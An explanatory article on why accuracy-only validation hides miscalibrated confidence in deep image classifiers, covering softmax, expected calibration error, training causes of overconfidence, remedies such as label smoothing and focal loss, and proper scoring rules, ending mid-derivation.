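# Why accuracy-only validation hides miscalibrated uncertainty in deep vision models

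## What does a vision model's confidence claim?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, such as a photograph or scan, to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. Along with the label, such a network outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as the probability that the label is right. Important decisions can depend on this number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low.

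A network's confidence can be read as the probability that its prediction is right only if the network is calibrated, meaning, for example, that predictions made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers mostly judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of labels that are right. Accuracy does not measure confidence, so a network can score well even when its confidences are much too high or much too low.

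### From pixels to a percentage

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. A network classifies an image by passing its pixel values through many layers of arithmetic to produce ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. Logits can be positive or negative, of any size, and can't be read directly as probabilities. For a photograph of a cat, the network might produce a logit of 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for deer and 0 for each of the other seven classes.

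The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ over $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

In the example, the exponentials are 54.6 for cat, 20.1 for dog, 2.7 for deer and 1 for each other class, and they add up to 84.4. Dividing by that total gives cat 65%, dog 24%, deer 3% and every other class a little over 1%. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence, so the output is "cat, 65%".

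Softmax makes the ten numbers positive and makes them sum to one, but it does not ensure that "cat, 65%" is right 65% of the time. Doubling every logit would leave cat as the top class but raise its confidence to 88%, even though the image is unchanged.

### What accuracy counts

Developers split their labelled images into separate sets. They fit the network's weights on the training set. They use the validation set to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and keep the test set for a final estimate of performance on new images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, for instance, used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 9,000 for testing. (People also speak of "validating" a model when they mean the whole check before use, test set included.)

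On a test set of $N$ images with true labels $y_i$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The cat photograph adds the same 1/9,000 to the total at 65% confidence as at 88%. It would add just as much at 11%, if that were enough to put cat ahead of the other nine classes. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, show real cases of this kind. They picked CIFAR-10 images on which a strong network and a crowd of human labellers had the same first choice. On some of these images the network was overconfident or underconfident, and on others it spread the remaining probability over the wrong alternatives, yet its accuracy on them was perfect.

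### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A network is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the network is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are, it is underconfident. The same network can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

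Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so overconfidence can only be established over many images, not from a single mistake. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that the classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" at 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" at 88%. But a perfectly calibrated network would also be wrong on about 17 of every 100 images that it labels at 83%. Because few images share exactly the same confidence, testers group predictions with similar confidence, which makes the measurement approximate. The most common summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over those groups.

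Calibration is also a limited property because it describes only average reliability across everyone whose image received the same confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, not on average.

### A decision that depends on confidence

A clinic might use a network to screen photographs of the retina for eye disease, labelling each one "healthy" or "diseased". A doctor reviews every photograph labelled "diseased", and the clinic has to decide which "healthy" ones to release without review. If a missed disease is 50 times as bad for the clinic and its patients as one extra review, releasing a photograph labelled "healthy" at confidence $p$ has an expected loss of $50(1-p)$, compared with 1 for referring it to the doctor. Release is the better choice only when $p$ is above 98%, so the clinic should release a photograph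 labelled "healthy" at 99% confidence but refer one with the same label at 90%.

If the network is overconfident, its "healthy" predictions at 99% confidence might be right only 90% of the time. Of every 1,000 patients released at that confidence, 100 would then have a missed disease, instead of the 10 the clinic had planned for. The expected cost per release would be 5 instead of 0.5, so referral would have cost less. A calibrated network with the same predicted labels, and therefore the same accuracy, would have referred these patients to a doctor.

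Jaeger and colleagues raise a serious objection to this argument: a rule for filtering out doubtful cases does not need calibrated numbers. The clinic could count the errors above each possible cut-off on labelled validation images and pick the cut-off that leaves few enough. This requires only scores that tend to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. They are correct about fixed rules like this, but calibration matters when somebody reads the percentage as a probability, for example a doctor who weighs it against a patient's symptoms, or a clinic that treats mistakes as more serious for some patients than for others.

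### Three things a user may want

The clinic might ask for calibrated confidence, or for higher uncertainty on wrong answers than on right ones. It might also want higher uncertainty on unfamiliar images, to trigger an alert when photographs arrive from a new type of camera, for example. A model can have one of these properties without the others, although research papers often treat them as a single quality, "good uncertainty".

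Calibration is different from the ability to rank errors. Suppose two networks both label the same 80 of 100 images correctly. The first assigns 80% confidence to every image, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the right ones. The second assigns 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one. Its scores rank the errors perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated because all of its 98% predictions are wrong.

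Real methods can also do well on one test of uncertainty and poorly on another. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, using the same type of network for each. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, made confidence far better calibrated than in an untreated network, but it was no better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, was the best at detecting unfamiliar images, but its scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images. The researchers had tuned it on image corruptions of one strength, and it lost its lead when they tested it on the next strength up.

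*VOLTA* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. The test measured AUROC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Two existing methods scored 0.84 and 0.86, above the 0.80 of the paper's own method, but they were considerably worse calibrated on familiar images. This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet benchmark because the comparison comes from the paper that proposes the better-calibrated method.

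The three qualities are still related in practice. Across the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested, most measures of performance rose and fell together to some extent, with the exception of detecting unfamiliar images.

A distribution shift occurs when the images a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on. Researchers call images from the training source in-distribution and images from elsewhere out-of-distribution. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. It may meet a blurred ape, an ape of a breed missing from the training set, a meerkat, or a photograph of a house number. The unseen breed is still an ape, and the network may well label it correctly. The meerkat has no correct label, because the only options are "ape" and "bear". Flagging images only because they are unfamiliar will therefore reject some correct answers and miss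 the network's errors on ordinary images. Medical images from a different scanner or hospital are usually like the unseen breed, in that the old labels still apply but the network may be less reliable at assigning them.

### Uncertainty from the image and uncertainty from the model

The causes of low confidence are usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, and more training examples do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more examples can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but can resolve only the uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

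A CIFAR-10 picture so coarse that the animal could be a cat or a dog is an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, to record how people's labels split on each one. If 30 out of 51 people choose cat and 21 choose dog, a sensible confidence for cat is about 59%, no matter how many other cat pictures the network was trained on.

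*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives an example of epistemic uncertainty. The paper's network had to label every pixel of a street scene and failed to mark out a footpath. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty was high on the footpath, but its estimated aleatoric uncertainty was not. A footpath is not ambiguous in the way the coarse animal is, and more training scenes like this one should help.

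Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful because they call for different remedies. In a 2026 tutorial, the medical-imaging group CREATIS-MYRIAD advises clinicians who see high aleatoric uncertainty to run another test, since the image itself is ambiguous. High epistemic uncertainty means the prediction is unreliable and the case would be a good addition to the training data.

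A single softmax output cannot separate the two causes, since 50% cat and 50% dog may reflect either. The standard approach is to obtain several predictions for the same image, for example from $M$ separately trained networks, and to look at whether they agree. It uses entropy, written $H$, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread: 0 when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. With $p_m$ for the probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ for their average,

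$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The remainder $I$, the mutual information, measures disagreement between the networks. If two networks both output 50% cat and 50% dog, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one outputs 100% cat and the other 100% dog, the average is still an even split and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

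In practice, the formula separates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty poorly. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between the two estimates of 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they estimated that part at 0.45 at most. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out that when a model has a systematic bias, common methods also overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Networks that share a mistake agree with one another, and the formula counts that agreement as low epistemic uncertainty.

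Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and its inputs. In the example of the coarse animal, a sharper photograph would resolve the "irreducible" doubt. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two words cannot cover all the quantities that researchers attach to them. They propose starting from the decision at hand and defining uncertainty as the loss a person should expect from the best available action. In the screening clinic, a photograph with a 99% probability of being healthy then has an uncertainty of 0.5, while every photograph below 98% has an uncertainty of 1, the loss assigned to a doctor's look. This calculation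 assumes the model's probabilities are correct, so an overconfident network makes the expected loss look smaller than it is.

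## Why can accuracy rise while confidence gets worse?

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, but confidence also depends on how far it exceeds the others. If a network gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 0, its confidence in the first class is 0.87. Doubling the logits raises this to 0.98 and halving them lowers it to 0.67, but the predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same.

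Write $\Delta_j$ for the margin between the largest logit and the logit of another class $j$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) uses this formula to show that confidence rises with every margin as long as the predicted class stays the same.

Ranking metrics can miss the same problem. *endoExplain* (2026) trained classifiers on colonoscopy images and chose its main checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) alone. AUPRC depends on how well the scores rank positive images above negative ones. The study then divided the logits by a fitted temperature, which cannot change AUPRC or any decision made at a threshold of 0.50 but does change which images pass a stricter threshold.

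### Three networks with the same accuracy

Suppose three networks each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and a clinic sends every image with a confidence below 0.90 to a human.

| Network | Confidence | Right answers | Images sent to a human | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 on all 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0.95 on 800, 0.70 on 200 | 760 and 140 | 200 | 40 |
| C | 0.90 on all 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

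Accuracy is 90% in every row. Only A is miscalibrated, because its confidence implies 10 errors in 1,000 images and it makes 100. C is perfectly calibrated but no more useful for referral than A, since it gives every image the same confidence. B is calibrated and gives many of its errors a lower confidence, so the human sees 60 of its 100 errors. This takes 200 reviews, 140 of them on images that B labelled correctly.

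Rescaling A's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 would turn it into C. The confidence would then be correct, but the same 100 errors would still pass. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) warns that in medical imaging, skipping a physician's review because of a confident wrong prediction can have disastrous consequences.

### How training inflates confidence

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class, averaged over the images. It reaches zero only if every true class gets a probability of exactly 1, and softmax approaches 1 only as the gap between the true class's logit and the others grows without limit. So even when a network labels every training image correctly, scaling up its logits still lowers the training loss.

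On new images, larger logits can raise the loss. For the logits 4, 2 and 0, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 if the first class is the true one, but raises it from 2.14 to 4.02 if the second class is. Suppose every image in a test set has these logits, and the true class is the first for 90% of them and the second for the other 10%. Doubling the logits then raises the average loss from 0.34 to 0.42, while accuracy stays at 90%. If the network were wrong on fewer than about 6% of the images, doubling would lower the average loss.

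Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs (passes through the training set). At epoch 150 they cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, to a tenth. From then on the test loss rose entirely because of misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified test images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, and its calibration error rose too.

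They also measured the size of the last layer's weights, which helps set the size of the logits. These weights were smaller early in training than those of comparison networks trained with another loss, but grew larger than them between epochs 150 and 250, as miscalibration set in. *Socrates Loss* (2026) reports a similar crossover against a different alternative loss. The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove cause and effect.

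*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that stopping training early can improve calibration in a much simpler classifier, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability for two classes. The proof assumes noisy labels and more parameters than training examples, so the model can fit the training set perfectly even though no model could do so on new data. If training continues indefinitely, the direction of the weight vector settles but its length grows without limit. The loss on new data then becomes unbounded, and the calibration error does not vanish. If training stops at the right moment, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of training data grows.

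The proof is limited in two ways as an explanation of image networks. Knowing when to stop training requires knowing the true parameters, which nobody does in practice. Training for too long can also reduce accuracy in this model, so the proof explains why confidence gets worse but not why accuracy might improve at the same time.

A second simple model shows how both can happen. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, considered two classes whose inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, and a linear classifier with weights $w$. Its error rate is

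$$\text{error} = \Phi\left(-\frac{a_w}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a_w$, the "expertise level", depends only on the direction of $w$. The length of $w$, measured relative to the spread of the data, sets the model's confidence level. The model is calibrated when its confidence level equals its expertise level. Suppose training raises expertise from 2 to 2.4 and confidence from 2 to 6. Accuracy then improves from 84% to 88%, but the model goes from perfect calibration to logits that are 2.5 times too large. Nothing in the training loss forces the two numbers to stay equal on new data.

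### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

In 2017, Guo and colleagues observed a network's accuracy improve while its probabilities became less reliable. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and lowered the learning rate at epoch 250. Test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped immediately. During the rest of training, test error fell from 29% to 27%, but NLL rose.

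They also varied four features of networks and their training:

- **Depth and width.** They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and added filters to a ResNet with 14 layers. Larger networks could be more accurate, but their ECE grew substantially.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique standardises the signals inside a network during training. It made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate and worse calibrated, at both low and high learning rates.
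- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty, well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy.

Guo and colleagues deliberately changed depth, so their experiment shows that depth affected calibration in those networks. Their statement that they "cannot claim causality" is a little too modest on this point. However, the experiment does not show how depth affected calibration, because a deeper network also fits its training images more closely and may generalise differently.

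Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed that these factors act through overfitting. In their experiments, networks were nearly calibrated on their own training images, and the following bound held across several architectures:

$$|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| \le |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|$$

In the extreme case, a network that trained forever on images it could fit perfectly would end up 100% confident in every prediction, so its calibration error on new images would equal its error rate. The general bound is an empirical pattern, and Carrell and colleagues say it does not hold universally.

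In their most useful experiment, they varied the supply of training data. They trained a small vision transformer, a type of image network, to tell synthetic pictures of cars from trucks. When it trained on the same 10,000 images repeatedly, its test ECE was below 0.05 early on, even though it misclassified more than 20% of test images. Its error then fell and its ECE rose, until the two were close. With fresh images in every epoch, ECE stayed low. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is better evidence that overfitting is a cause of miscalibration than a comparison of large and small networks would be.

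However, the bound only limits how bad calibration can get, and the choice of loss has a large effect within that limit. Mukhoti and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with different losses and got nearly the same test error: 4.95% with cross-entropy, 5.0% with the Brier score, and 5.25% with focal loss, which down-weights images the network already gets right. ECE was 4.35%, 1.82% and 1.48%, respectively. If the three networks fitted their training images about equally well, the bound was about the same for all of them, and only the cross-entropy network came close to it.

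Size alone is also a poor explanation. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer model whose number of parameters can change while the input size stays fixed. The results suggest that extra parameters can improve calibration when the number of training examples stays the same. This is a reason to doubt any general rule about size, but it may not apply to deep networks because the model trains only its last layer.

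In 2025 *h-calibration* (2025) still described the causes of overconfidence as "hypothesised or empirically observed". Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tested one candidate more directly. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and tracked its ECE together with its sharpness, meaning how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. With ordinary gradient descent the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83 on training images and 0.96 on test images. (Training ECE was therefore not close to zero throughout, as Carrell and colleagues had found in their networks.)

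Morosini and colleagues tested whether sharpness was the cause by changing the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. SAM, which favours flatter regions of the loss, reduced sharpness but left the peak in training ECE about as high as before, so flatness alone does not produce calibration. Muon, which evens out the size of updates in different directions, lowered training ECE without keeping the network in flat regions.

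With Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test images. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large margins Muon produced on the training set. They designed a loss that controls the margins, and it improved test calibration without reducing accuracy, with the largest improvement for Muon. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the loss directly changes the suspected cause, though the evidence comes from small vision tasks.

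### What happens when developers select by accuracy

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) points out that the validation metric a developer uses to choose a checkpoint determines which model ships. Mukhoti and colleagues took three checkpoints from their cross-entropy run on CIFAR-10, each the best by a different validation metric.

| Measure used to choose | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
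| ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| NLL | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| Classification error | 344 | 5.0% | 4.46% |

Selecting the model by classification error instead of NLL cut mistakes by a quarter but nearly doubled the calibration error. The network, data and training method were the same, so the selection rule is responsible for the difference, although the result comes from a single run.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes a network trained on microscope images of breast tissue. Late in training, its validation accuracy stayed constant while its calibration error rose considerably. Its ability to separate the classes hardly changed, so the rise in validation loss came from worse calibration. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

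*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this habit to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident, while the base language models it tested were well calibrated. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out data and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in their data and in how often each example is repeated during training.

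There are still good reasons to select checkpoints by accuracy. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compared ways of choosing checkpoints on image datasets and found that selecting by the target metric was among the most reliable ways to get a good score on it. Selecting by a loss sometimes gave accuracy well below the best available. One reason is that negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. If a network gives three classes 34%, 33% and 33% and the first is true, its answer is right and its NLL is 1.08. If it gives two classes 51% and 49% and the second is true, its answer is wrong but its NLL is only 0.71.

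Berta and colleagues argue that selecting by plain loss isn't ideal for calibration either. They split the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. The two are lowest at different epochs, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. They recommend applying temperature scaling after each epoch and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling. They tested this with two types of network on three image datasets, training each combination ten times. It gave a lower final test loss than selecting by plain loss and then scaling, and did so more consistently than selecting by accuracy.

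Clarté and colleagues likewise found that, in their model, choosing the strength of the weight penalty by classification error gave the best accuracy but consistent overconfidence. Choosing it by loss gave better calibration, with some underconfidence. After temperature scaling, the model chosen by error had the lowest error rate and was also very well calibrated. Selecting by accuracy is therefore most harmful when a developer releases the confidences without recalibrating them.

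### Training methods that lower confidence

Several training methods counteract overconfidence by making extreme probabilities less attractive. Label smoothing does this by changing the labels. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which a one-hot label $y$ (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) becomes

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

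for $C$ classes, with $\lambda$ typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target for a cat picture is 91% cat and 1% for each other class. A margin of about 4.5 between the logits produces exactly those probabilities, and a larger margin now raises the training loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) shows, in work on language models, that smoothing acts approximately as a penalty on differences between logits.

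The target depends on a number the developer picked and not on how often the network is right. If a network gives 91% confidence on new images and is right on 98% of them, it is underconfident by seven points. Mukhoti and colleagues' results with light smoothing show how much the effect varies:

- On CIFAR-100, smoothing cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 17.52% to 7.81%. The fitted temperature was still above 1, so the network remained overconfident.
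- On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the ECE of a Wide-ResNet from 3.23% to 4.26%. The fitted temperature was 0.8, which makes the logits larger, so the network had become underconfident.
- On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ECE hardly moved, from 15.32% to 15.23%. But the fitted temperature went from 1.4 to 0.7, a sign that smoothing had replaced overconfidence with underconfidence of about the same size.

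*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard smoothing also applies the same constant to every image, whether or not human annotators agree about it. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) point out that networks are underconfident on some training images to begin with, and that uniform smoothing addresses only overconfidence. They use the network's internal features to adjust the smoothing in either direction, and report lower ECE while maintaining accuracy.

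Mixup blends random pairs of training images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "70% cat, 30% dog", so the loss penalises a 100% confident answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* cites earlier work in which mixup substantially improved calibration. Mixup carries a similar risk to smoothing, because the network learns modest probabilities from blends and then has to classify ordinary photographs, which may be much easier. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes a more direct method, logit normalisation, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training so that the network cannot lower its loss just by scaling up its logits.

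Focal loss changes the loss function. If $p$ is the probability given to the true class, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 3$, an image whose true class already has 90% probability produces a gradient on the last layer's weights that is only 0.4% as large as under cross-entropy, according to the formula that Mukhoti and colleagues derive. Training therefore mostly stops raising the network's confidence on images it already classifies well.

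However, minimising focal loss does not recover the true probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that its minimiser picks the right top class but is underconfident whenever its top probability is between 50% and 100%. For example, with two classes and $\gamma = 3$, the output that minimises the loss for an image with a true probability of 96% is only 70%. At low top probabilities, which can occur with many classes, the minimiser can be overconfident instead.

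*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) explains why a loss with this defect often improves calibration. The loss makes the network underconfident on its training images, while overfitting makes it overconfident on new ones, so the two errors partly cancel. If so, the benefit depends on how much the network overfits. The errors did not cancel in one of Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. On a dataset of film-review sentences, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ raised ECE from 7.37% to 16.05%, and the fitted temperature of 0.5 points to strong underconfidence.

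Class-weighted losses distort probabilities for a different reason. When a disease is rare, developers often multiply the loss on diseased images by a weight so that the network does not neglect them. Suppose an image has true class probabilities $\eta_k$ and class $k$ has weight $w_k$. The expected weighted cross-entropy is $-\sum_k w_k \eta_k \log q_k$, and the output that minimises it is

$$q_k = \frac{w_k\,\eta_k}{\sum_j w_j\,\eta_j}$$

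With a weight of 9 on disease and 1 on health, an image with a 10% chance of disease gets an output of 50%. An image with a 20% chance gets 69%, and the network labels it "diseased" even though the patient is probably healthy. That may be the right decision if missing a disease does great harm, but 69% is the wrong number to give a doctor as the probability of disease. If the network has minimized the weighted loss, dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling to sum to one recovers the true probabilities. If the network has also overfitted, this removes the distortion from the weights but not the overconfidence.

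## How is calibration measured, and when do the measures mislead?

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 metrics for estimating calibration from test predictions. Papers on image classifiers mostly report ECE, which is easy to compute but also easy to misread. A network can have an ECE of zero even when its confidences are useless, and a perfectly calibrated network usually gets an ECE above zero.

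### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. It groups test predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and shows each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points below the diagonal mean the network is overconfident at that confidence level, and points above it mean the network is underconfident.

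Small choices in drawing a reliability diagram can change what it shows. Lane advises placing each point at the average confidence of its bin rather than at the bin's centre. Suppose most predictions between 0.9 and 1.0 have a confidence of 0.99 and 95% of them are right. A point drawn at the centre, 0.95, would sit exactly on the diagonal and hide four percentage points of overconfidence. Error bars help too, because a bin may hold few images. With 20 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so a point may be well off the diagonal by chance.

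### ECE step by step

ECE reduces the diagram to one number. Suppose a test of 1,000 images fills four bins:

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

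The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.058, so confidence is about 6 points away from accuracy on average. In general, with $n$ images in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of images in a bin and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. The vertical bars around the gap remove its sign, so the 0.058 does not reveal that this network is underconfident between 0.7 and 0.8 and overconfident elsewhere. The result also depends on the bins. With a single bin for all 1,000 images, the underconfident predictions would offset some of the overconfident ones and the ECE would be 0.052. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe 15 bins of equal width as the most popular choice.

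Three variants change one step each:

- **Maximum calibration error** is the largest gap in any bin, 0.10 in the example. It suits people who worry about the worst case, but a bin with a handful of images can decide the result. *Socrates Loss* leaves it out for that reason.
- **Equal-mass ECE** uses bins that each hold the same number of images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 give most images a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all the images in the top bin and very few in the others.
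- **Classwise ECE** checks the probability of every class, not just the predicted one. For each class, it compares the probabilities the network gave to that class with how often the class was the true one, and then averages over classes.

The classwise version matters when a less likely class is the dangerous one. Suppose a network labels skin photographs "benign" at 70% and gives melanoma 20%. If "benign" is right 70% of the time, ordinary ECE is zero, whether melanoma turns up in 20% of these patients or in 1%. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a related imbalance in models that classify clinical conditions, with substantially higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class for every choice of bins. But classwise errors need many images per class. ImageNet's validation set has only 50, which Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and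 Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, considered too few for a classwise analysis.

Classwise calibration is still weaker than joint calibration, which requires the whole list of predicted probabilities to be right at once. Joint calibration is the strictest definition and the hardest to test, because almost no two images get the same list.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. The two common ones are the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL), and neither needs bins. Both can score all the class probabilities or just the confidence. To score just the confidence $\hat{p}_i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong:

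$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - r_i)^2 \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[r_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1-r_i)\ln(1-\hat{p}_i)\bigr]$$

If a prediction made with confidence $\hat{p}$ has a true chance $q$ of being right, its expected Brier score is $(\hat{p}-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\hat{p}$, and the first is smallest when $\hat{p}=q$, so the score is proper.

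The multiclass Brier score sums the squared differences between predicted probability and outcome over every class. Lane notes that some people then divide by the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this makes the score for the same predictions 1,000 times smaller, so Brier scores from two papers may not be comparable.

The three earlier networks, all 90% accurate, show how these measures differ. Network A has 0.99 confidence on every image, B has 0.95 on 800 images and 0.70 on 200, and C has 0.90 on every image.

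| Network | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| B | 0 | 0.080 | 0.281 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |

ECE shows that A is miscalibrated but does not distinguish B from C, even though C's confidence does not indicate which of its answers are wrong. B has the best Brier score and the best NLL.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains the ranking. Suppose $n_m$ images share the confidence $p_m$ and a share $a_m$ of them is right, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

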